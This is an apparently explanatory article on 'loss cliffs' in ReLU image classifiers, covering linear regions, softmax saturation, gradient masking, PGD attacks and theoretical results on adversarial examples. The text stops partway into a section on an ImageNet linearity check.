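# Loss cliffs in neural classifiers: how a ReLU network can be flat at one input and badly wrong right beside it

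## What is a loss cliff?

A loss cliff is a place in a neural-network classifier's input space where the loss, which measures how wrong the network is, is low and almost flat at one input but high at another input very close by. For example, an image classifier might label a photograph correctly with near-total confidence, and keep that confidence when the pixels shift a little. One more tiny shift in the same direction then reduces the confidence to almost nothing. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) raised this possibility in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, while trying to make image classifiers harder to fool. Loss cliffs matter because many methods for attacking, defending and testing networks rely on the slope of the loss at a single input, and that slope is almost useless as a guide next to a cliff.

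### From pixels to a loss

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so each is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network passes this list through a series of layers, each of which typically multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. That function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes it as piecewise linear with a kink at 0. The slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink.

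The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results over all classes. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −ln(p), where p is the probability of the true class. Woods and colleagues give an example with 1,000 classes, the number in the ImageNet image-recognition challenge. If the true class has a logit of 10 and the other 999 have 0, the true class gets a probability of 95.7%, and the loss is about 0.04. Fairly small changes in the logits can make this prediction badly wrong. If the true logit falls to 3.8 and one rival's rises to 6.2, the true class drops to 2.9%, the rival gets 32.1%, and the loss rises to about 3.5.

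The input gradient is the set of derivatives of the loss (or a logit) with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. Training instead uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, with the images held fixed. The input gradient points in the direction in which the loss or logit rises fastest, and its length, or norm, is the rate of that rise for a very short step.

### How attacks use the gradient

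Whether a distance is short depends on the measure. The L2 distance between two images is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. Adding 0.01 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves it by 0.01 in L-infinity and by about 0.55 in L2.

An adversarial example is an input that looks practically the same as an ordinary one but gets a different answer from the network. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) use the standard formal definition, which is based on the shortest perturbation r, in L2 distance, such that the network assigns x + r to a different class from x. Finding that perturbation exactly is rarely practical for a large network, so attackers follow the gradient instead. The main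 method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Walter and colleagues credit to Aleksander Madry and others. Despite its name, PGD increases the loss, and the basic version uses only the gradient to choose a direction. The attacker computes the input gradient, takes a small step uphill, moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step has gone too far from the original image, and repeats. In one experiment, Walter and colleagues took ten steps of 2/255 each and let no value change by more than 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

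### Three numbers

Three numbers describe a loss cliff at an input x: the norm g of the input gradient at x, the distance d from x to a point with high loss, and the rise h in the loss between the two points. There is a cliff when g is close to zero, d is small and h is large. The gradient at x predicts a rise of at most gd over a distance d, so a quick check is to compare gd with h. With g = 0.01 and d = 0.1, the largest predicted rise is 0.001. If the loss rises by 3.5, the prediction is too low by a factor of 3,500.

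None of these numbers has a standard threshold. The closest published definition covers two of them. Walter and colleagues call a classifier (δ, ε)-robust at a labelled input if the loss rises by at most ε anywhere within distance δ. A cliff violates that property at a small δ and a large ε, and also meets the condition on g, which their definition doesn't include. One guide to choosing ε is their observation that, with k classes and cross-entropy loss, a rise of more than ln(k) guarantees that the prediction changes, because the original class then has a probability below 1/k and some other class must have a higher one. For ten classes ln(k) is 2.3, and for 1,000 it is 6.9.

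It also matters whether the gradient near zero is that of the loss or that of the logits. Take a classifier with two classes, and let the margin m be the logit of the true class minus the other logit. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Suppose m is 10 at x and falls linearly by 100 per unit of distance. The gradient of the loss at x has a norm of only 0.0045, because softmax is nearly saturated there, yet at a distance of 0.2 the margin is −10 and the loss is 10. This is a cliff by g, d and h, even though the margin's gradient at x shows which direction leads to the high loss. Woods and colleagues had a worse case in mind, in which the logits themselves are flat at x.

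### Where the term comes from

Woods and colleagues tried to make the network flat at each training image by adding a penalty that pushes the derivatives of the logits with respect to the input towards zero there. An attack changes the output at a rate that depends on these derivatives, so shrinking them should force the attacker to change the image more. They hoped that each training image would become a "stable point" with a "neighborhood of validity" around it, and that the bends the network needs to tell classes apart would fall between these stable regions.

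They also acknowledge a weakness in this in the same passage. Even if the gradient is zero at every training point, an activation function like ReLU doesn't guarantee that it stays zero in any neighbourhood of those points, so a loss "cliff" might be "arbitrarily close to any training point". They attribute this partly to overparameterisation, meaning that the network has so many adjustable weights that the training data determine its behaviour at the data points but not between them. They use the phrase once more in their experiments, where they say they added adversarial training (training on images that an attack has altered) to try to find "loss cliffs". The term doesn't seem to have caught on elsewhere.

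This claim means only that a zero gradient can't rule out cliffs, and it leaves open whether trained networks have them. Its wording also needs a small correction. A ReLU network is made up of linear regions, and the gradient of the logits is constant inside each one, so a zero gradient in the interior of a region stays zero for some distance. That distance has no guaranteed minimum, so the nearest kink could be 0.1 away or a millionth.

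A zero input gradient at every training image doesn't show that the network classifies nearby images correctly. It also gives PGD no direction to step in from those images, even if a misclassified image is right next to one of them. A defender who tests the network with PGD may therefore mistake a failed attack for robustness, which is one form of gradient masking. An attacker who finds the right direction by other means can still reach the misclassified image.

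### Things that are easy to confuse with it

A network can have adversarial examples without a loss cliff. Suppose a network has a single output f(x) whose sign decides between two classes. If f were linear, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ in the right direction along the gradient would bring the output to zero, and any longer step would flip the class. With an output of 2 and a gradient norm of 10, that's a step of 0.2. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that deep ReLU networks with random weights are usually close enough to linear, over a relatively large ball around x, for this to work. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proves that, for random networks with narrowing layers, gradient descent with small enough steps finds such an example nearby. In these cases, computing the gradient at x already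 reveals the slope.

At a point where the gradient is zero, the same formula divides by zero. Read naively, it puts the nearest adversarial example infinitely far away. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) spells out the condition that prevents this misreading: the argument holds only if the linear piece around x is large enough to contain the adversarial example. A cliff lies beyond the edge of the piece. (Random weights aren't trained weights, so the theorems don't settle which case is more common in practice.)

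A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) defines robustness by whether an L-infinity ball around the input touches that boundary, which depends on distance and not on how steeply the loss rises. An input can cross a boundary while the loss rises gently, with a slope detectable from far away, in which case there is no cliff. The loss can also rise sharply without the input crossing any boundary. With 1,000 classes, the true class's probability could fall from 95.7% to 1%, raising the loss from 0.04 to 4.6, and that class would still rank first if the other 999 shared the remaining probability evenly.

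The word "cliff" also has an older use, in work on recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at every time step. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) takes a network with one hidden unit, runs it for 50 steps, and plots the error against its two parameters. The plot has a steep wall. Grosse and Ba call such places cliffs in *Exploding and Vanishing Gradients*, a University of Toronto lecture. A linear version of the network shows why the error changes so sharply. After 50 steps its state is x₀w⁵⁰, whose derivative with respect to the weight w is 50x₀w⁴⁹. If x₀ = 0.5, the derivative is about 0.14 at w = 0.9 and about 2,670 at w = 1.1. A training step taken at the wall can move the weights far away, so the paper proposes gradient clipping, which scales the gradient down whenever its norm exceeds a threshold.

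Those cliffs are in parameter space, where the weights change while the data stay fixed, and they are dangerous because the gradient is far too large. A loss cliff in input space occurs when the image changes and the trained network stays fixed, and the gradient at the original image is far too small to reveal it. Clipping limits the size of each training step, and there's no reason to expect it to flatten the loss around an image.

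We also can't infer much about flatness over the inputs from flatness over the weights, or the reverse. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) compares an ordinary network with a robust one, both with about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their loss surfaces look alike over the weights but differ over the inputs, where the original images are at the bottom of a small, sharp valley for the ordinary network and a wide, flat one for the robust network. A surface plot shows only two directions in the 3,072-dimensional input space, so it's fine as an illustration but could easily miss a cliff.

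### RMSE, attack ARA and BTR ARA

Woods and colleagues measure the size of a perturbation by its root-mean-squared error (RMSE), which is its L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of input values. At any resolution, an RMSE of 0 means no change, and 1 is the change from an all-black image to an all-white one. They say an RMSE of 0.013 would generally be invisible on CIFAR-10.

Their main score is the accuracy-robustness area, or attack ARA. They draw test images until the network has classified 1,000 correctly, then run a 450-step attack on each of those to find the smallest perturbation that changes its class. Misclassified images count as needing zero perturbation. They then plot accuracy against the perturbation size an attacker may use. The attack ARA is the area between this curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. If the curve falls roughly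 linearly, the area is about ½·S·(A−N), where A is the accuracy on clean images, N is the naive accuracy, and S is the perturbation size, measured as RMSE, at which the network's accuracy falls to N. Their most robust CIFAR-10 network has A = 0.684 and S ≈ 0.07, so the formula gives ½ × 0.07 × 0.584 = 0.0204, close to the measured 0.0197. An ordinary network of the same design, a 44-layer ResNet, scores 0.0013.

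Comparing the two networks by attack ARA alone can mislead. The one that Madry's group trained adversarially has an attack ARA of 0.0124, well below the other's 0.0197, but its clean accuracy is 90.9%, and it is more accurate than the other until the RMSE passes about 0.013.

Attack ARA is also limited when two classes resemble each other. A network may get much better at recognising vehicles, yet a small perturbation may still make it mistake a car for a truck. Woods and colleagues therefore add the "better than random" (BTR) ARA, which requires the attack to push the probability of the true class below 1/V, where V is the number of classes. This is equivalent to raising the loss above ln(V), or 2.3 on CIFAR-10. The most robust network has a BTR ARA of 0.0450, more than double its attack ARA. The ordinary ResNet has a BTR ARA of 0.0014, barely above its attack ARA of 0.0013, which suggests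 that once its prediction changes, very little further perturbation is needed to push the probability of the true class below 1/V.

Neither score measures the gradient at the original image, so a low ARA could mean either a cliff or a steady steep slope. Both scores also depend on how good the attack is. Woods and colleagues suspected that the BTR ARA of one of their ReLU networks was too high, because the attack had trouble following the network's gradients and may have missed smaller perturbations.

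## How can a ReLU network be flat at one point and steep right beside it?

The slope of a ReLU network depends on which hidden units are on, and a tiny change to the input can switch a unit on or off. A unit that has no effect on the logits at one image can therefore have a very large effect at an almost identical one.

### Linear regions

A hidden unit is on when z, the number going into its ReLU, is positive, and off when z is negative. For any one input, you could delete the off units, remove the ReLU from the on units, and get the same logits. The remaining network only multiplies by weights and adds constants, so its logits are an affine function of the input, meaning a fixed matrix times the input plus a fixed vector.

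The list of on and off states is the activation pattern, and the same matrix and vector apply while the pattern stays the same. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) write the logits as Vx + a, where V is the product of the weight matrices with a diagonal matrix of ones (for on units) and zeros (for off units) between each pair. The rows of V are the input gradients of the logits, so these gradients are constant wherever the pattern holds. Each hidden unit's z is also affine there, so requiring a unit to keep its state puts the input on one side of a hyperplane. A linear region is the set of points on the correct side of all these hyperplanes, one per hidden unit, so it is a convex polytope.

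At an edge between two regions, some unit's z is 0. The unit contributes nothing on one side and z times its outgoing weight on the other, which is also 0 at the edge. The logits therefore have the same value from both sides, but their slopes can differ. In a network with one hidden layer, crossing the edge of a unit with input weights w and output weight v changes the logit's gradient by vw, and the architecture sets no limit on the size of v or w. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) defines the edges as the points where the input gradient is discontinuous. A loss cliff in a ReLU network is therefore a steep but continuous rise that can start abruptly at an edge.

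Two neighbouring regions can also have the same slope. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives the example of a network with an entire layer off, where changing which units are on in other layers may not affect the output. However, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that if every layer has at least one unit on in both regions, the gradients differ for all weight settings outside a set of measure zero. The difference may still be too small to produce a cliff.

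### A cliff with one hidden unit

Take a classifier with two classes, a single input x, and this margin:

m(x) = 5 − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.01)

The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), as before. There is one hidden unit, which is off below x = 0.01 and on above it.

| x | z of the hidden unit | Margin | Probability of the true class | Loss | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.01 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0 |
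| 0.009 | −0.001 | 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 0 |
| 0.012 | 0.002 | 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 47 |
| 0.015 | 0.005 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | −5 | 0.7% | 5.007 | 993 |

At x = 0 the gradient is exactly 0, so it predicts no rise. At x = 0.02, which is about five brightness steps out of 255 if x is a pixel, the classifier is as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one. The three numbers from the previous section are g = 0, d = 0.02 and h = 5.0 here.

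The cliff can be much closer to x = 0. With slope a and edge b in place of 1000 and 0.01, the margin reaches −5 at x = b + 10/a. Setting b = ε/2 and a = 20/ε puts that point at a distance ε from zero. The table uses ε = 0.02. For ε = 0.000001, the slope is 20 million, but the loss and gradient at x = 0 are the same as in the table.

A ReLU network can have a steep slope without any single large weight. Ten layers that each double the signal give a slope of 1,024. So do 1,024 units in one layer that switch on at the same point, each with input and output weights of 1.

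The example also works for images. Let x₀ be a CIFAR-10 image and u a unit vector in its 3,072-dimensional space, and replace x in the formula with u·(x − x₀), the distance moved along u. The network now has a cliff in the direction u and is flat in every direction perpendicular to u. A random step of length 0.02 typically moves only about 0.02/√3072, or 0.0004, along u, far short of the edge at 0.01. A random step would typically need to be about 0.55 long to reach the edge, whereas a step straight along u crosses it after 0.01.

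### How close is "arbitrarily close"?

In a fixed network, an image strictly inside a linear region is a positive distance from the nearest edge. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) shows how to compute that distance. It is the smallest value, over all hidden units, of the absolute value of the unit's z divided by the norm of its input gradient. In the example, this is 0.01/1 = 0.01. If the logits are flat at the image, they stay flat for at least this distance, which we can call the flat radius.

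The network can't change its prediction within the flat radius. Croce and colleagues turn this into a guarantee by comparing the distance to the nearest region edge with the distance at which the affine formula predicts a change of class. If the predicted change is closer than the edge, it is the true nearest change. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest change. Flat logits always give this lower bound, because the formula never predicts a change. The class may change well beyond the bound, since the logits may stay flat past the edge or fall gradually. In the example, the guarantee covers a distance of 0.01, but the class changes at 0.015.

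A training set has finitely many images, so if a network's logits are flat at all of them and none is exactly on an edge, the smallest of their flat radii is positive and works for the whole set. But no single radius works for every network that fits the data. For any radius, some choice of a and b puts a cliff inside it without changing the loss or the gradient at the training point. Cliffs can be "arbitrarily close" in this sense, but continuity rules out a single network with high-loss points at every distance from a training image, however small.

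An image exactly on an edge is an exception. ReLU has no derivative at 0, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets it to 0, as Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, point out. If m(x) = 5 − 1000·ReLU(x), PyTorch therefore reports a gradient of 0 at x = 0, although the loss starts to rise immediately to the right and the flat radius is zero. The convention can also produce a slope that is simply wrong. Jordan and Dimakis write the function x as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for which PyTorch gives a slope of 2 at zero instead of 1. Images almost never land exactly on an edge, because the edges have no volume. (An all-black image in a network without added constants does, since every z in the first layer is then 0.)

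### How steep can it get?

A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so one of them has the largest gradient. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) equates the norm of that gradient with the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output can change per unit of distance. Jordan and Dimakis prove a more general version that also covers networks with several outputs.

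This limits how much the loss can rise near a given image. With two classes, the loss never rises faster than the margin falls. If the margin's Lipschitz constant is K and the logits are flat out to a radius r, then at a distance t > r from the image the loss has risen by at most K(t − r). Equivalently, a rise of h needs a distance of at least r + h/K. In the example, K = 1,000, r = 0.01 and t = 0.02, so the loss can rise by at most 10, and it actually rises by 5.0. With more classes, if K is the Lipschitz constant of all the logits together, measured in L2, the limit on the rise is larger by a factor of √2.

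So every network has a limit, K, on how sudden its cliffs can be, but K may be huge and is hard to compute. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends this to other ways of measuring distance and proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that the difficulty grows steeply with the number of inputs. Jordan and Dimakis show, under a similar assumption, that for the L1 and L-infinity distances no efficient method can even guarantee an estimate of K within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network.

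Multiplying the norms of the layers' weight matrices is an easy way to get an upper limit on a network's Lipschitz constant, but the limit can be far too high. Suppose the output is 1000·ReLU(x) − 1000·ReLU(x). This function is zero everywhere, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product of the norms is √2 × 1000√2 = 2,000.

### Three ways to be flat

In the one-unit example the logits are flat because the unit is off, and the same can happen in a deeper network. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) works through a toy network with two units in its first hidden layer. The units' edges divide the plane of inputs into four parts. In the part where both units are off, the later layers receive the same numbers for every input, so the output is constant. The logits can be flat even if no whole layer is off, as long as every route from the input to the logits passes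 through a unit that is off.

The logits can also be flat while many units are on, because their effects cancel. The gradient of a logit is a sum over all the open paths through the network, meaning the routes from input to output on which every unit is on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Consider this margin:

m(x) = 1015 − 1000·ReLU(x + 1) − 1000·ReLU(0.01 − x)

For every x above −1, it equals the margin in the first example. At x = 0 both units are on, and their slopes of −1000 and +1000 cancel. At x = 0.01 the unit contributing +1000 turns off, so nothing offsets the other unit's slope of −1000. The number of units that are on is therefore a poor guide to how close a cliff is, and a cliff can start where a unit turns off just as it can where one turns on. Exact cancellation is fragile, since changing one of those output weights from 1000 to 1001 leaves a slope of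 magnitude 1 at x = 0. But a training method that penalises the gradient at x = 0 pushes the weights towards this kind of balance.

The remaining possibility is softmax saturation, which flattens the loss without flattening the logits. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin between the true class's logit and the other logit. Its slope with respect to m is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is −(1 − p) times the margin's gradient. When p is 0.9999, the loss gradient is 10,000 times smaller than the margin's gradient.

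The previous section's example, in which the margin falls steadily from 10, is a cliff of this kind, and it can occur without a ReLU. The slope of the margin can be used to predict that cliff, but not one that follows a stretch of flat logits.

Confidence can also increase without any change in robustness. If the margin is 2 and its slope is 1, the slope of the loss is 0.12. Multiplying both logits by 10 leaves every prediction the same but reduces the slope of the loss to 0.00000002. A tiny loss gradient is therefore very weak evidence that the nearest misclassified input is far away.

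With more than two classes, every rival class also contributes to the loss gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this gradient as the true logit's gradient times −(1 − p), plus each rival logit's gradient times that rival's probability. All of these factors shrink to zero as p approaches 1. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rearrange the sum for a correctly classified input. The largest coefficient, 1 − p, multiplies the gradient of the difference, runner-up logit minus true logit, and the terms for gaps between lower-ranked classes have smaller coefficients. Within a linear region the logits' gradients are constant, so the loss gradient changes only when the probabilities do. Thaker, Giampouras and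 Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, write the loss gradient as a matrix that is fixed within each region, multiplied by the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits.

Limited numerical precision makes saturation worse. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic with two classes, p rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17, so the true logit's term drops out of the gradient. The rival's probability is still above zero, so its term remains, and the computed gradient is tiny and can point the wrong way. Once the margin passes about 104, the rival's probability rounds to 0 and the computed gradient is exactly zero.

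Croce and Hein found such vanishing gradients in a published CIFAR-10 model trained to be robust. Almost every entry in its loss gradient was zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant restored useful gradients without changing any prediction, so at least part of the model's flatness came from the softmax, not the logits.

### Why the training data don't forbid a cliff

Suppose the training set has just two examples, a cat at x = 0 and a dog at x = 1, and let m be the cat logit minus the dog logit. Here are two networks that fit them:

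- m(x) = 5 − 12.5·ReLU(x − 0.1) + 12.5·ReLU(x − 0.9)
- m(x) = 5 − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.01) + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.02)

Both networks have a margin of 5 in favour of the right answer at both examples, so they have the same training loss, 0.0067. Both also have a gradient of exactly zero at both examples, so a penalty on those gradients doesn't favour either one. The network with slopes of 12.5 changes its answer halfway between the cat and the dog. The other network gives a 99.3% probability of dog at x = 0.02.

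Woods and colleagues attribute this freedom between data points to overparameterisation. Extra hidden units can make the function worse there without worsening the fit to the data. For instance, adding the three units −1000·ReLU(x − 0.01) + 2000·ReLU(x − 0.02) − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.03) to the gentler network lowers its margin to −5 at x = 0.02, right beside the cat, and changes nothing below 0.01 or above 0.03.

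Training is more likely to produce some of the networks that fit than others. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours the gentler network here, and the training algorithm may also be biased toward simple functions. Neither rules out a cliff, but both are good reasons not to assume that a network will have one just because it could.

Making a network smaller can also force it to be steeper. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that if a model with p parameters (p is no longer a probability here) fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p). A model that fits this closely with only about as many parameters as examples must therefore be steep somewhere, and a smooth fit needs about nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and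 3,072 dimensions, the formula gives about 55 when p = n and falls to 1 at about 154 million parameters, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Bubeck and Sellke suspect that the effective dimension of real images is much lower than the number of pixels, which would reduce the number of parameters needed.

The proof is a counting argument. The inputs must have a property called isoperimetry, which means that a function without steep slopes takes nearly the same value at almost all of them. Such a function is very unlikely to match n random labels of +1 and −1. The probability is at most about e^(−nd/L²) if its Lipschitz constant is L. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so L² must be at least about nd/p for any of them to match the labels.

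Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops isoperimetry and gets a weaker limit, of order √(n/p), for any distribution of inputs in a bounded space. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and examples that aren't independent. The original theorem uses squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) credits Das and others with extending it to common classification losses.

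These theorems show that overparameterisation alone doesn't explain loss cliffs. Extra parameters allow cliffs, but they also make a smooth fit possible. Bubeck and Sellke describe one that puts a smooth bump of fixed width around each training point and needs about n(d + 1) parameters. A steep slope could be far from any training image or right at one, where the gradient would reveal it, and the theorems don't determine which.

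Bubeck and Sellke also explain that they use the largest gradient, not the average, because a function can fit all the data even though its average squared gradient over the input distribution is exponentially small. This would be impossible in one dimension, where a cliff raises the average. Between x = 0 and x = 1, the mean squared slope of the margin is 10,000 for the network with the cliff and 125 for the gentler one. In thousands of dimensions, though, the steep parts can take up so little of the space that they barely affect the average. A network could therefore have cliffs even if its average gradient were small over the whole input distribution, and not just at the training images.

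### Isn't the example contrived?

The network in the table is untrained, with weights chosen to produce a cliff. It is still a counterexample to the claim that a zero gradient at every training image guarantees a safe neighbourhood around each one, and one counterexample is enough to refute that claim. It doesn't show how often trained networks have cliffs.

There are theoretical reasons to think these cliffs might be uncommon. One is the result from the previous section that networks with random weights are usually close to linear around an input, which *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* proves for a fixed number of layers. The proof splits the change in gradient between two points into one term per layer, and each term depends on which units in that layer have switched. In a wide network with random weights, the switched units together have little effect on the gradient.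 The input may well be very close to the edge of its linear region, but crossing the edge barely changes the slope. Random networks whose depth grows quickly enough with the input dimension also lack cliffs, because they compute a function that is nearly constant.

In the one-unit example, the entire slope comes from a single unit. For a large network to have a cliff, either a few units must have an outsized effect, or many units must switch within a short distance and push the logits in the same direction. Random weights rarely produce either arrangement, but training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and it can reduce a penalty on the logits' slope at the training images by moving that slope elsewhere.

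## Do trained classifiers have loss cliffs?

Nobody seems to have counted the loss cliffs in a trained network, so the evidence is indirect. It suggests that ordinary classifiers often have cliffs produced by softmax, where the loss is flat because the network is confident but the logits still slope. Cliffs that follow a stretch of flat logits are probably much rarer, since attacks that start from the gradient at the original image usually succeed.

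A direct count would need the three numbers g, d and h for every test image. The gradient norm g is easy to compute, and so is the rise h once you know where the loss is high, but the distance d is hard to find. Researchers usually look for a nearby high-loss point with a gradient-based attack. These attacks fail at a cliff, so the count would need a search that doesn't rely on the gradient at the image. Woods and colleagues don't attempt such a count for their own networks.

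### How close is the nearest edge?

In a ReLU network, flat logits can begin to slope only at the edge of a linear region, so an image can have a cliff of this kind nearby only if it has an edge nearby. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that the edges are very close to the images.

With N hidden units, a line through input space could cross up to 2^N regions. Hanin and Rolnick prove that for random weights and biases, the average number is far smaller and roughly proportional to N times the length of the line segment. A unit's z usually doesn't oscillate much along a segment, so it passes through zero, adding an edge, only a few times. Hanin and Rolnick also prove that the average distance from a random input to the nearest edge is at least a constant divided by N.

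To see whether this changes with training, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, to a test accuracy of 95–98% and computed the distance to the nearest edge for 10,000 random inputs. The average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, and was similar when they used training or test images instead. For a network with three hidden layers of 64 units, N is 192 and the range is 0.002 to 0.008. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, that is like changing one pixel by half a brightness step to two steps.

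Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude, so some inputs were much closer to an edge than average. These were also small networks on an easy task. If the same rule holds for large image classifiers, which have far more units, their inputs are even closer to an edge.

### Why a near edge isn't enough

A cliff also needs the slope to change a lot. Suppose the margin is flat at an image, and a step of length 0.1 in some direction crosses 1,000 evenly spaced edges, each of which changes the slope by 0.1. If the changes are equally likely to be up or down, they mostly cancel, so by the end of the step the slope is typically about 3 in either direction and the margin has moved by roughly 0.2. If all 1,000 changes are downward, the slope reaches −100 and the margin falls by 5. Only the second case is close to a cliff, even though the edges are equally near the image in both.

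Hanin and Rolnick didn't measure how much the slope changes at an edge. An edge can be close to an input either because its unit's z is near zero or because the unit's input gradient is large. The second case is more worrying, because a unit with a large gradient can make the logits steep as soon as it switches on. They suggest that large gradients at some units may partly explain the shortest distances, but leave the question to future work.

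In one of their examples, a ReLU network with only 3n + 4 units can produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, but adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases destroys most of the teeth. A network can be constructed to compute an extreme function like this, but is unlikely to end up with one by chance.

### Random networks are close to linear

The near-linearity of random networks is a stronger argument against cliffs. As before, the sign of a single output f(x) decides between two classes. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* starts by bounding the error in using the gradient at x to predict f after a step u. The error is at most the length of the step times the largest change in the gradient within that distance of x. In the one-unit example, the gradient of the margin changes by 1,000 within 0.02, so the bound is 20. The actual error is 10,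 because the gradient at zero predicts a margin of 5 and the true margin is −5.

For the prediction to hold as far as the decision boundary, the gradient needs to be steady over a distance of about |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* states this as a smoothness condition:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + v)‖ ≪ ‖∇f(x)‖ for every v with ‖v‖ ≲ |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖

When this condition holds, the slope at x is a good guide to the slope anywhere between x and the decision boundary. Logits that stay flat and then drop steeply would violate the condition.

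The paper proves that the condition usually holds and that a single step along the gradient flips the sign of f. The theorem applies to networks with independent Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers, no bias terms, and no layer too narrow compared with the widest one. For any fixed non-zero input x with d values, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the step's length relative to ‖x‖ is at most a constant times √(log(1/δ)/d).

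The step is therefore of order ‖x‖/√d, which is the root-mean-square pixel value of the image. A CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5 has a length of about 28. A perturbation of this order has a length of about 0.5 and an RMSE of about 0.009, less than the 0.013 that Woods and colleagues say would generally be invisible. This estimate ignores the constant, which grows exponentially with the number of layers.

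Two earlier results cover narrower cases. Daniely and Schacham assume that each layer is much narrower than the one before, and get the same order of distance up to logarithmic factors. They show that the gradient's norm stays above a fixed positive value throughout a ball around x, so a path that always follows the gradient keeps changing the output until its sign flips. This lower bound rules out flat logits within the ball, though it doesn't prove that the function is nearly linear there. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that one gradient step is enough to flip the sign for two-layer networks. If ‖x‖ = √d, the output is typically about 1, and so is the step length.

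The result also holds for two-layer networks with other activation functions. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that one step flips the sign of the network's output with high probability, and that the step's size relative to the input shrinks to zero as the input dimension and the width grow.

### What random weights leave open

These theorems assume that the input is chosen before the random weights are drawn, so the weights contain no information about it. Training, however, fits the weights to particular images, and Woods and colleagues feared a cliff beside those same images.

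A ReLU network without added constants can't be flat at an input where its output is confident. Doubling the input to such a network doubles the output, so f(x) = ⟨∇f(x), x⟩. If the output is 5 at an image of length 28, the gradient's norm must be at least 5/28, or about 0.18. The one-unit example can be both flat and confident because it has the constants 5 and 0.01, and real classifiers usually have constants too.

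The width condition, if taken literally, also excludes every real network. The proof requires the narrowest layer to be wider than a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, and the exponent is 240 for each hidden layer. The theorem is better read as describing what happens as networks grow, and its constants may be much larger than necessary. The paper lists as an open question whether networks keep this nearly linear behaviour after training.

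In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with every image scaled to a length of 28. They then used gradient descent to look for adversarial examples near 1,000 images, and found one within a few units of most of them. Training hadn't removed the slope that gradient descent follows, at least for most of these images. The experiment doesn't show whether that slope was steady between each image and its adversarial example.

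### A linearity check on ImageNet

Woods and colleagues roughly checked linearity on a much larger network, a ResNet-18 that they trained on ImageNet to 65.6% accuracy. If the network is locally linear, a logit changes by at most about the number of input values, times the average change to each value, times the average size of the logit's derivative with respect to each value.

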